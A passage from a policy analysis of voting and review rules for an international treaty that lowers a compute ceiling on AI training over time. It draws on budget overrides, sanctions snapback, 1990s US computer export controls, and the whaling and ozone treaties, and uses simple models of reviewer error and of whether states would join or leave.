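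Congress preferred temporary overrides to repeal partly because official budget forecasts had to assume that the cuts would happen, which made permanent repeal appear as a large new expense. In July 2012 the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of freezing fees for ten years at $273 billion. By February 2013 its estimate had fallen to $138 billion, mainly because spending on doctors had been lower than expected. Congress also had no broadly supported replacement for the formula. This history is another reason to let reviewers of a compute ceiling correct a bad rate with the same majority that a long hold requires.

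The formula may still have had some effect. Most of the override laws froze fees, and none raised them by more than 2.2 percent in a year. Doctors facing a large cut may have been willing to accept a freeze, as Romer and Rosenthal's model suggests. But *Repealing and Replacing the SGR* (House Ways and Means Committee Democrats, 2015) put the total cost of the overrides since 2003 at nearly $170 billion.

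The supercommittee's automatic cuts held up somewhat better. The committee's failure triggered the process that led President Obama to order cuts on 1 March 2013, according to *March 1 Joint Committee Sequestration for Fiscal Year 2013* (2013), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. Both parties disliked the cuts, but their disagreement over what should replace them gave the default some protection. Even so, Congress raised the Budget Control Act's spending limits for every year from 2014 to 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Increasing the BCA Spending Limits*.

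Congress could also avoid the limits without raising them, by labelling spending as an emergency or as the cost of overseas operations. The Senate Budget Committee counted nearly $1 trillion of spending permitted by adjustments to the limits, on top of the spending permitted by raising them. The original limits were supposed to save a little over $900 billion. Easy exemptions could similarly weaken a compute ceiling, even while its schedule remained formally in force.

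The Iranian snapback was much harder to cancel. Sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China wanted it to do so, but they needed nine of the fifteen votes, and even then Britain, France or the United States could use a veto, which normally blocks Council action, to let the sanctions return. On 19 September 2025 a resolution to continue the relief received four votes. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions for six months also received four.

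The scheduled fall of a compute ceiling would have weaker protection than the snapback did. If a hold takes ten of fifteen votes, it takes six members to keep the ceiling falling, whereas under the snapback one permanent member was enough. The states that wrote the treaty can also change the schedule by amending it, just as Congress could amend its own laws. If they could do so by an ordinary majority, opponents of a cut would take the matter from the reviewers to the states. Amendments that weaken the schedule should therefore need at least as large a majority as reviewers need to loosen the ceiling.

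### Who bears the cost, and who accepts the law

The sanctions on Iran fell mainly on a country that had no vote in the Council at the time. Doctors had no vote in Congress either, but they had lobbyists in Washington and patients in every district. A lower compute ceiling would most heavily burden the countries with the largest AI developers, above all the United States and China. No voting rule can stop governments that powerful from ignoring a cut or leaving the treaty. If cuts applied equally to both countries, at least neither would have to fear that only the other would benefit.

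A default also depends on governments accepting that it is lawful. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. They argued that the notice was invalid because the three European governments that sent it had broken their own commitments and had not properly used the agreement's dispute procedure. Western governments treated the sanctions as binding again, but sanctions are much weaker when two of the target's most important partners do not enforce them.

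The United States had already invoked the same procedure in August 2020, although it had left the nuclear agreement in 2018. Nearly all the other Council members said it had no right to do so because it was no longer a participant. A month later the United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but the Council and most governments carried on as before. The clause was as automatic in 2020 as in 2025, and the veto protected it in the same way, but fewer governments accepted in 2020 that it had been lawfully triggered.

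A ceiling that falls on a fixed date avoids some disputes, because no government has to give notice or prove that another state broke its promises. Governments can still disagree about whether a vote to hold the ceiling passed, whether an absent member counted, or whether an exemption was valid. If each side then applied a different ceiling, inspectors would not know which training runs to stop. The treaty's secretariat could guard against this by publishing each month's ceiling well in advance and changing the published figure only after it has certified a vote. A government that disputed the result would then at least have seen the figure and had a chance to challenge it earlier.

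## How the design guards against error, and the errors it adds

A ceiling is too high if it allows a training run that produces a dangerous model, and too low if it forbids one that would have been safe and useful. The design protects better against a ceiling that is too high than one that is too low, because the ceiling is easier to lower than to raise.

MIRI says its threshold is meant to allow the most advanced AI possible without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. It concedes that a threshold set too low would forgo "a huge amount of value" and calls one set too high "very dangerous", but it doesn't quantify either harm. Too low a threshold might mean that some medicines arrive years late or never, while in the worst case MIRI has in mind, too high a threshold results in a superintelligence that nobody can control.

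By this standard, MIRI's starting ceiling is probably too low. MIRI believes the leading models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but it would forbid new models of that size as a precaution. AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and tests measure a model's abilities poorly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff an unknown distance away, where the driver should brake hard.

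People with other aims would judge the same ceiling differently. In MIRI's example, someone worried mainly about lost jobs might want no new model to surpass the existing ones, since even small improvements could put people out of work. Reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the ceiling is too high. The treaty should specify which dangers the ceiling is meant to guard against, so that reviewers at least try to answer the same question.

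### Irreversible mistakes

The usual argument for accepting a ceiling that is somewhat too low comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) studied when a society should develop a wild area that it could not restore afterwards. They showed that if people will later learn more about what the area is worth, leaving it alone has additional value because it keeps both options open. Society should therefore sometimes preserve the area even when development has the higher expected benefit, and this holds even for people who don't mind risk. Claude Henry (1974) independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, finding that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible choices too often.

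An example with invented numbers shows how this works for a ceiling. Suppose larger models have an 80 percent chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 10, and a 20 percent chance of causing harm of 35. Raising the ceiling now yields an average gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 35 = 1. Now suppose that waiting a year would halve the benefit but let reviewers find out for certain whether the models are safe. They would then raise the ceiling only if the models were safe, for an average gain of 0.8 × 5 = 4.

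The result depends on what the reviewers learn and how much of the benefit is lost by waiting. If they are as uncertain after a year as before, raising the ceiling then would yield 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 35 = −3, so they would leave it alone and gain nothing. If the delay removes nine tenths of the benefit, waiting yields only 0.8, and they should have raised the ceiling at once.

MIRI gives some reason to expect that reviewers would learn. Developers use formulas called scaling laws to predict a model's error from the compute used to train it. They hold only if algorithms and data stay the same, so they currently forecast poorly. MIRI thinks they might support solid predictions if a halt had effectively stopped progress in both, though someone would still have to work out what a given error rate means for real abilities. But the ceiling needs a schedule only if algorithms keep improving, and scaling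 laws would then be least useful to reviewers, just when they most needed a forecast.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. A patient may die before a drug arrives, and a research group that breaks up may never re-form. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that restrictions delay the benefits of AI along with the risks, and judges that some loss of speed is probably worth it. MIRI's comparison to a driver stopping in fog omits this harm, because the driver loses only time.

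If both choices are irreversible, Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument does not automatically favour the lower ceiling. Reviewers have to compare how much each choice rules out. Releasing an uncontrollable system would rule out far more than a year's delay would. A ceiling that stayed too low for thirty years would be harder to defend, especially if the models it prevented carried only a small risk of moderate harm.

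### A jump when the limits end

A long period of restraint could also end in a sudden jump in capability. Compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress much, so researchers would keep finding better methods that developers could not use at full scale. Meanwhile, the training compute a dollar buys would grow about 30% a year, according to an estimate Barnett cites.

Suppose the largest run before the treaty used 10^26 FLOP, efficiency triples every year, and the treaty collapses after five years. A developer could then use the same budget to train a model with about 900 times the effective compute. Those gains might arrive within a few months of the collapse, whereas without a treaty they would have arrived over five years, and testers could have examined several generations of models.

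The jump is even larger relative to what was legal the day before the treaty failed. If the ceiling started at 10^24 FLOP and the schedule kept the effective ceiling constant, the increase would be about 90,000-fold. Under a fixed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, it would be about 370-fold, because the effective ceiling would already have risen 243-fold. The hybrid therefore protects better while the treaty lasts but leads to a larger jump if it fails.

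These figures assume that factories keep making AI chips and that methods discovered on small models work as well on large ones. Restrictions on research would reduce the jump. Reviewers could also imitate Dalrymple's gradual increases by loosening the ceiling in small steps as the evidence improved, letting testers study slightly larger models each time. But every step would need ten votes, and without them the gap would keep widening.

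### Eight votes or ten

Suppose fifteen reviewers are voting on a proposal to loosen the ceiling. Each of them judges independently whether it is safe, and each is right 70 percent of the time. A wrongful loosening passes if enough of them make a mistake at once. If m votes are needed, the probability of this is

P = Σ C(15, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(15−k), for k from m to 15

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers from fifteen. The same method gives the chance that a justified loosening gets too few votes.

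| Votes needed to loosen | Wrongful loosening passes | Justified loosening fails |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (ordinary majority) | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 9 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 10 (two thirds) | 0.4% | 28% |
| 12 (three quarters) | 0.01% | 70% |

Compared with an eight-vote rule, the ten-vote rule blocks between four and five more of every hundred harmful proposals and about 23 more of every hundred justified ones. If harmful and justified proposals are equally common, the ten-vote rule is better only if a wrongful loosening does at least about five times as much harm as blocking a justified one.

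At exactly that ratio, requiring nine votes would be better than either. Requiring ten becomes the best choice when a wrongful loosening does about 13 times as much harm as a missed justified one. A three-quarters rule would be best only at a much higher ratio, since it blocks most justified proposals even though the typical reviewer supports them.

The required ratio also depends on who makes the proposals, which affects how many are justified, and on how accurate the reviewers are. If one proposal in five is justified, the ten-vote rule beats the eight-vote rule once a wrongful loosening does 1.2 times as much harm as a missed one. If four in five are justified, the required ratio rises to about 20. When half of the proposals are justified, the ratio is about 2 with reviewers who are right 60 percent of the time and about 14 with reviewers who are right 80 percent of the time. Better reviewers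 weaken the case for a supermajority because an ordinary majority of them seldom makes a mistake.

Missing a justified loosening often means a year's delay, since members can propose it again the next year, whereas they may be unable to undo a catastrophe. But most wrongful loosenings would probably do no great harm. If one in a hundred led to a catastrophe and the rest did nothing, the catastrophe would have to be about 500 times as harmful as the delay to reach a ratio of five. MIRI would surely say that it is. Someone who expects large benefits from AI and only moderate accidents would disagree, and drafters who choose a voting rule are deciding between these views.

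### When reviewers share a mistake

Real reviewers would not judge independently. They would read the same inspection records, and many would rely on the same few laboratories for tests.

Suppose the fifteen reviewers fall into three groups of five, and each group follows a different laboratory. If each laboratory is independently right 70 percent of the time, a wrongful loosening passes whenever at least two of the three are wrong, which happens 21.6 percent of the time. Two groups have ten votes between them, so requiring ten votes instead of eight changes neither this rate nor how often a justified loosening fails.

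In a less extreme case, the reviewers judge independently nine times out of ten, but the tenth time a faulty test misleads all of them. A wrongful loosening then passes 14.5 percent of the time if eight votes are needed and 10.3 percent if ten are needed. The ten-vote supermajority therefore makes this mistake only about 1.4 times rarer, compared with about fourteen times rarer when the reviewers are always independent.

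Under a treaty, a second set of tests would guard against error better than a few extra votes would. The second team should choose its own tests and preferably use different data, because two teams that run the same faulty test will get the same wrong result. The secretariat could also ask reviewers to record their judgments before discussing them, so that the first speaker doesn't sway the others.

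### Drift towards the lowest estimate

The voting rules also let mistakes build up over time. An unjustified tightening needs eight votes and has a 5 percent chance of passing. If one is proposed every year for ten years, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass. Reversing it then takes ten votes, and with independent reviewers that attempt fails 28 percent of the time.

A second source of drift affects even reviewers who follow the data faithfully. Suppose the highest safe effective ceiling never changes, and each yearly review produces one independent estimate of it. The estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log10 scale, so about two thirds of them fall within a factor of two of the true value. If the reviewers adopt every estimate below the current ceiling and never raise it, the ceiling ends up at the lowest estimate so far. The lowest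 of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, or about 0.46 on this scale, so after ten reviews the ceiling is on average about 2.9 times too low.

If efficiency triples every year, an error of this size sets developers back nearly a year. The error grows with the number of reviews, averaging 1.8-fold after three and 3.6-fold after twenty. It also grows when the estimates are noisier. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the ceiling would be 5.9 times too low after ten reviews. Ho's 80 percent interval for the yearly gain in efficiency, from 2 to 50, implies a standard deviation slightly above 0.5.

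The table compares ways to reduce the drift. It assumes a standard deviation of 0.3, ten yearly estimates (forty in the third row), and a ceiling that starts at the right level. The averages are on the log scale.

| Rule | How far too low the ceiling is on average |
|---|---|
| Adopt every lower estimate and never return | 2.9 times |
| The same, but cuts may total no more than threefold | 2.5 times |
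| Average four independent estimates at each review | 1.7 times |
| Cut only after two estimates, and only to the higher one | 1.4 times |
| Let every cut lapse after a year | 1.3 times |

A cap does little to improve the average outcome, but it limits the worst ones. Without it, the ceiling would end below a third of the correct level in 44 percent of cases. Averaging the four estimates reduces error only if their errors have different sources. A confirmation vote needs fresh data, because a second vote on last year's estimate would usually repeat last year's mistake. Cuts that lapse perform best here partly because the example assumes a correct schedule. If the schedule were wrong, the ceiling would return to the wrong level each time a cut lapsed.

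A ceiling that is too low is also hard to recognise, because nobody trains the larger models that would have turned out to be safe. Testers may discover that a ceiling is too high when they find dangerous abilities in a new model. Reviewers could partly address this imbalance by allowing a few closely supervised test runs above the ceiling, though those runs would carry some risk.

The drafters may want some downward error. If a ceiling that is too high does much more harm than one that is too low, reviewers should aim below their best estimate. They should choose that margin openly, for example by setting the ceiling at half the estimate. The downward drift instead produces an unplanned margin whose size depends on how noisy the data are and how often the reviewers meet.

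### American limits on computer exports

In the 1990s, the United States required licences to export fast computers to countries such as China and Russia. It set the speed limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and officials had to justify relaxing it. If they did nothing, the limit became stricter in practice, because more ordinary machines exceeded it every year. A falling compute ceiling would likewise restrict more developers over time, so its reviewers could expect regular demands for relief.

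McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, report that the limit rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996, exporters needed a licence to send computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China, Russia and similar countries, or above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers there. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

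Congress made the controls harder to relax in November 1997, in the defence act for fiscal year 1998. The act required exporters to notify the government before selling these countries a computer above 2,000 MTOPS. Several agencies then had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter needed a licence. The President could change the notification level only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, the report had to cover whether foreign suppliers offered such computers, every significant military use of them, and the effect of those uses on national security.

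The act made it easier to add countries to the list than to remove them. The President could add a country without any wait, but to remove one he had to send Congress a justification and wait 120 days. He could not remove nuclear-weapon states outside NATO at all, which kept China and Russia on the list. For the notification level, however, the wait applied to any change, including a reduction.

The table shows the four increases that President Clinton announced under the act. The first two licence levels applied to civilian buyers only.

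| Announced | Licence level (MTOPS) | Notification level (MTOPS) | Notification level took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | March 2001 |

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), the July 1999 increase in the licence level for civilian buyers took effect immediately, while exporters had to wait about six months for the new notification level. The licence levels of August 2000 and January 2001 also took effect at once. Drafters of a compute treaty could make the same mistake if they protected the main ceiling but let an ordinary majority change the limit on post-training.

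The lower notification level still did some good while it lasted. Westin told the Senate in *Export Controls* (2001) that exporters completed 3,764 notifications between February 1998 and September 2000. The Commerce Department asked for a licence application in 204 of these cases, and 165 of those did not lead to an approved licence. Once the notification and licence levels were both 85,000 MTOPS, the government stopped routinely reviewing sales below the licence level.

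Computer makers and their supporters in Congress soon objected to the wait. In the debate recorded in Congressional Record's *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (2000), Representative Ike Skelton noted that the computing power available at a given price doubled every 18 months, and that the wait took up six of those months. Zoe Lofgren complained that Congress took only 30 days to review sales of tanks and missiles, and that the rules treated Sony's PlayStation 2, a games console, as a supercomputer. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000, and the increase of January 2001 was the first under the shorter wait. Opponents of the controls tried to repeal all the rules in May 2003, but the House voted the repeal down by 217 to 207.

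Skelton's complaint would also apply to a compute ceiling. If a loosening takes effect after six months, as in the rules suggested earlier, a schedule that divides the ceiling by three each year will have lowered it by 42 percent in the meantime. Reviewers should therefore vote on the ceiling that will apply when the loosening takes effect, not on an increase over today's ceiling.

GAO had to assess each justification and repeatedly found them inadequate. The July 1999 report discussed the economic importance of the computer industry but did not assess the effect on national security. Westin pointed out that when officials raised the level to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001, they did not mention that computers of that speed could run all but four of the 194 military applications in a government-sponsored study.

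The next increase, to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, had the weakest support. Officials predicted that servers that fast would be widely available by early 2002 and named ten manufacturers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a machine by May, and that some of the others had no plans to. The prediction had come from the industry, and an industry group's letter had prompted the revision. Commerce officials told GAO that they had not formally studied foreign supply because the industry had made its case informally.

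Even so, presidents revised the controls seven times between 1993 and January 2002 and raised the limit almost a thousandfold. Most of the changes came in the last two years. The licence level for civilian buyers in China and Russia rose 27-fold between July 1999 and January 2002, while Skelton's rule of doubling every 18 months would have justified about a threefold rise. Some of the increase made up for the period from 1996 to 1999, when the level did not change, but the rise over the whole six years was still well above the sixteenfold that his rule gives.

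The act required reasons for an increase but gave nobody the job of rejecting bad ones. Congress could have stopped an increase only by passing a law, which the President could veto. GAO could criticise a report but not send it back, and it was still finding the same gaps in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). A ten-vote rule is a stronger check because members who find the evidence weak can vote against the proposal. The American experience also suggests that the people who want a higher ceiling should not be the main source of that evidence.

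GAO showed that officials justified the increases badly, but not that the old limits were right. Its *Export Controls* (2000) called the controls ineffective because buyers could link uncontrolled machines into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS when the licence level was 28,000. The State Department later used the same point to defend the 2002 increase. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that clusters did not match a single fast computer. Westin also warned that the 85,000 level came almost a year before the Defense Department expected buyers to reach that speed by clustering. Higher limits may have been justified, but officials probably raised them too early.

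## Whether states would join and stay

The review rules matter only while the states with the largest AI developers belong to the treaty. A government deciding whether to join will weigh what it gains from other states' restraint against what it loses by restraining its own developers. It will also consider how likely later votes are to increase that loss, and what it would lose by leaving.

### The condition for joining and staying

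Let B be the value to a state of the restraint that others would drop if it stayed out. Let L be its loss under the ceiling it accepts on joining, D the extra loss if later votes go against it, p the probability that they do, and K the cost of leaving, such as sanctions or a damaged reputation. After an unfavourable vote, the state stays if

B + K ≥ L + D

Before it joins, it knows that it could still leave later. It therefore joins if

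(1 − p) × (B − L) + p × max(B − L − D, −K) > 0

With invented values of 10 for B, 6 for L, 12 for D and 40 percent for p, the state gains 4 from membership if the votes go its way, and loses 8 if they don't and it stays. If it would lose 2 by leaving, it would leave after a bad vote, so joining is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.6. If it would lose 20 by leaving, it would stay after a bad vote, so joining is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.8, and it doesn't join. Raising the loss from leaving makes members more likely to stay, but it also deters cautious governments from joining.

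The hybrid's published schedule makes L easier to predict, and its limit on how much faster than scheduled reviewers may tighten the ceiling reduces D. Requiring a supermajority to loosen the ceiling raises B, because other states' restraint will last longer, but it also makes a bad result harder to reverse.

### The lowest ceiling that can last

Some states are indispensable, meaning that if one left, the others would drop their own limits. Suppose, for illustration, that an indispensable state loses 4 units for every tenfold cut in the effective ceiling below 10^25 FLOP. Its B is 6 and its K is 2, so it can bear a total loss of 8, and it leaves once the effective ceiling falls below 10^23. If eight reviewers vote for 3 × 10^22, the state gives notice, the others abandon their limits, and soon no ceiling remains.

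The effective ceiling therefore cannot stay below 10^23 under any voting rule. If a second indispensable state would leave once the ceiling fell below 3 × 10^23, the lowest ceiling that can last rises to that level. The same limit would apply to the earlier example with five blocs, where the hybrid settled at the level the second most cautious bloc wanted.

Reviewers who know the ceiling at which a state would leave can stop tightening there. But the ceiling also falls without a vote, so if the schedule outpaces algorithmic progress, it will reach that level anyway, and ten of the fifteen members will have to vote to save the treaty. Six members who think the state is bluffing can block that vote. They may be right, because a state has a strong incentive to exaggerate how soon it would leave, and nobody else can check its claim.

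Members can also lower the exit level by increasing the benefits of membership or the penalties for leaving. In this example, each extra unit of either divides the exit level by about 1.8.

### What the lock offers and what it threatens

A government that cancels data centres and lets research teams disperse risks falling behind if a rival later gets the ceiling raised. If raising it takes ten votes, the government needs only five reliable allies to block the change, rather than the seven it would need if eight votes were enough. The high threshold is therefore most useful to states that expect to keep their promises and doubt that others will.

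The rule looks much worse to a state that expects to lose votes. Six members with no large AI developer among them would lose little by refusing a justified loosening, and some might welcome the time to catch up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months. If efficiency triples each year, a seven-month lag equals about a 1.9-fold difference in compute. Under a common ceiling the follower can close much of that gap, so the leader may suspect that members who block a loosening care more about its lead than about safety. That suspicion would be hard to prove or disprove.

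Which effect is stronger probably depends on how dangerous governments think AI is. Finke expects states that believe strongly in the risks of AI to care less about their sovereignty. The lock would then attract the most worried governments and put off the least worried. That is a serious problem if the agreement cannot work without one of the least worried states.

### Small states and the two large developers

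Most countries would gain very little safety by joining. The United States and China will not abandon their limits because a state with little frontier AI stays out, so that state gets most of the safety anyway. It would also lose little by joining at first, because few of its developers could afford a training run at the ceiling. As the ceiling falls, the treaty restricts more developers, and by 10^22 FLOP these include universities and small firms in almost every country.

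A small state might also profit from staying out and hosting data centres for foreign developers. Members would need to offer it something, or threaten to cut off its supply of chips, to persuade it to join.

The United States and China are in the opposite position. Each one's restraint depends on the other's, so B could be large for both, but outsiders can do little to punish either. Leaving may also become less damaging over time. Losing access to foreign chips, for example, would hurt China less once it made good ones itself. A treaty that satisfied both governments at signing could therefore fail the staying condition years later, even if no reviewer had voted to tighten the ceilings.

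Both would probably demand a veto, which MIRI's draft gives them. A veto would conflict with a supermajority rule, which lets enough members overrule any one of them. How serious the conflict is depends on what the veto covers.

| Decision that either state can veto | Effect on the hybrid |
|---|---|
| Loosening | One state can keep the ceiling falling, where it would otherwise take six |
| Tightening | The schedule continues, but a majority of reviewers can no longer speed it up |
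| A scheduled cut | One state can stop the decline, so the schedule protects nobody |

A veto over scheduled cuts would destroy the design. Vetoes over loosening and tightening would leave the default decline intact, since the ceiling would keep to its schedule unless both governments agreed to change it. But they would end the one-way review, and with it the quick response to a sudden advance in algorithms. That would be a serious loss, but a treaty missing either state would be worth much less. Finke mentions a related compromise, in which relaxing the limit would require the agreement of a named group of signatories but not of the others.

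### How long the treaty lasts and how a state leaves

Finke studies when states should relax an international limit on training compute. He judges possible conditions for relaxing it by how accurately they track the danger, whether states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent. He ranks accuracy first and sovereignty second. Preserving sovereignty here means leaving a government a plausible way out if its view of AI changes, and he expects such views to change faster than in other fields. He thinks a government without a way out is more likely to break the agreement, especially if nobody can switch off its chips.

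Finke points out that a council of experts might weigh the risks differently from the governments that appointed it, or be more or less cautious than they are. Governments would see any expert body with binding powers as a limit on their sovereignty and be less likely to join.

He therefore recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, subject to the parties' approval. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

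Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on how long a data centre takes to build. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to train at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members who gave notice when construction started could still stay ahead. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out.

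The table shows the exit terms of the eight treaties he compares. He lists the notice period for the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X of that treaty sets it at three.

| Treaty | Notice | Members that left |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan, which gave notice in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, though many states dispute it |
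| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty | 6 months | None |
| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1 year | None |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol | 1 year, after the first four years | None |

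Longer notice periods did not reliably keep members in. The naval treaty had the longest notice period in the table, but it ended because one party's notice terminated it for everyone. None of the eight treaties has a test for when its purpose has been achieved.

Finke's proposal differs most from the hybrid when talks fail, because his limit ends unless the parties agree to keep it. Deadlock therefore favours whoever wants larger training runs. His limit also doesn't fall while it is in force, so it would weaken every year as algorithms improved.

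Drafters could still put a falling ceiling inside a five-year term. A ceiling that falls threefold each year from 10^24 FLOP reaches its lower limit after a little over four years, so governments would renegotiate at about the time the schedule needed replacing. But a four-month notice period for withdrawal would not protect a state from a sudden tightening. If a lower ceiling takes effect thirty days after the vote, a state that gives notice at once must still obey it for about three months.

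In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Barbara Koremenos found that states are more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they are unsure how its benefits will be divided. A fixed term lets them see how the agreement works and then renegotiate. In the 1960s, several countries without nuclear weapons would not accept an unlimited Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the negotiators settled on 25 years. But the treaty let a simple majority decide how long to extend it, and in 1995 the members made it permanent. An end date therefore fully reassures a government only if the other members can't extend the treaty without its consent.

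Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states keep many treaties because those treaties require little of them. They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper treaties, they argue, are harder to sustain and need stronger penalties because states gain more by breaking them.

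By this measure, the hybrid gets deeper every year. Suppose unrestricted developers would increase their training compute fourfold a year while efficiency tripled. Under a fixed ceiling, the gap in effective compute between the best unrestricted model and the best legal one would widen fourfold a year. If the ceiling instead fell threefold a year, the gap would widen twelvefold a year, or 144-fold after two years rather than 16-fold. Penalties strong enough at the start would probably soon be too weak.

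In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the same three researchers argued that a group can cooperate more deeply if it starts with the most willing states and admits others gradually. This approach suits countries with little frontier AI, which could join later. It doesn't help if the United States or China is unwilling, because the ceiling achieves little until both have joined.

### Whaling and ozone

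The *1946 Whaling Convention* gives each member of the International Whaling Commission one vote. Most decisions take a simple majority of those voting, but changes to catch limits take three quarters. In 1982 the members voted to reduce all commercial catch limits to zero from the mid-1980s. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions, one vote more than needed. Lifting this moratorium also takes three quarters, and because zero is now the default, just over a quarter of those voting can keep it in place.

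Members could opt out of a change by objecting within a set period. For example, a 1951 notice, *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention*, records that Australia objected to one subparagraph about sperm whales. The other changes took effect automatically on 18 November, but the objection delayed the disputed one for a further 90 days.

Norway objected to the moratorium and still hunts whales commercially as a member. Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection in the 1980s after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It continued to hunt under an exemption for scientific research, then left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

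The three-quarters rule was probably not the main reason Japan left. In September 2018 the members rejected Japan's proposal to resume some commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27, so it would also have failed under a simple majority rule. The three-quarters rule may have mattered more in 2006, when a non-binding declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary passed by 33 to 32. If a simple majority could have changed catch limits, whaling states might have regained some commercial quotas that year. But many members opposed commercial whaling even for plentiful species, and a different voting rule would not have resolved that disagreement.

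The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* of 1987 came close to the hybrid in one respect, because it made stopping a scheduled cut slightly harder than adopting a deeper one. It scheduled a cut in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, to half their 1986 level. The cut would apply unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Other adjustments, including deeper cuts, also took two thirds of the parties voting, but these had to represent only half of total consumption.

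The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved that date to 1996. According to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the cuts agreed in Copenhagen in 1992 bound every party. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the general rule, under which such decisions normally take effect six months after the parties receive formal notice. The whaling convention gives states a right to object, but the protocol does not, so a state must comply or leave. Governments accepted this only for substances that the protocol already covered. Adding new ones requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

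A 1990 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, in the text published by the UN Environment Programme, removed the consumption requirement for adjustments. Since then, the two-thirds majority needed for an adjustment has had to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. This change reduced the power of large consumers and prevented either group from imposing a change on the other. Finke counts 197 parties, and none has withdrawn.

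The Montreal Protocol's voting rule explains only part of its success, because the parties have so far adopted adjustments by consensus. Chemical companies had developed substitutes for CFCs, and some stood to gain from a CFC ban. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund financed by richer countries paid their additional costs. China and India joined after the parties agreed on the fund. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members.

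Whaling states had no comparable compensation and no substitute for the hunt. If the whaling convention had used the ozone treaty's voting rules, Norway might have left it as well. A few countries might have objected to particular ozone cuts under the whaling rules, but most would still have had good reasons to comply. The voting rules seem to have had more effect on whether dissatisfied members objected or left than on how many were dissatisfied. A government that considers large models valuable and manageable would see a compute ceiling as more like the whaling limits. The ceiling would look more like the ozone treaty if smaller models could do most of what people wanted from large ones.

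### Making the lock easier to accept

Opt-outs like those in the whaling convention would ruin a compute ceiling if an indispensable state used one to avoid the schedule. A narrower right could work, letting a state opt out of an early tightening adopted by an ordinary majority as long as it kept to the scheduled ceiling. If the schedule cuts the ceiling to a third each year and reviewers can move a cut forward by at most a year, the objector's ceiling would never be more than three times everyone else's. The schedule would remain hard to loosen, but reviewers would lose much of their power to respond to danger. If one of the two large developers opted out, the other would probably follow.

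Weighting votes by compute might reassure only one of the states with the most to lose. If the United States held 60 percent of the world's AI compute and China 20 percent (figures chosen for illustration), the United States could tighten the ceiling or block any loosening by itself, while China could do neither. Requiring majorities in two groups of states, as the ozone treaty does, is more balanced. But if the group of frontier states has only two members, a majority means both of them, so each has a veto. With five members, a majority is three, and no single state has a veto. In either case the ceiling becomes harder to loosen, because loosening it would need ten votes overall as well as a majority in each group.

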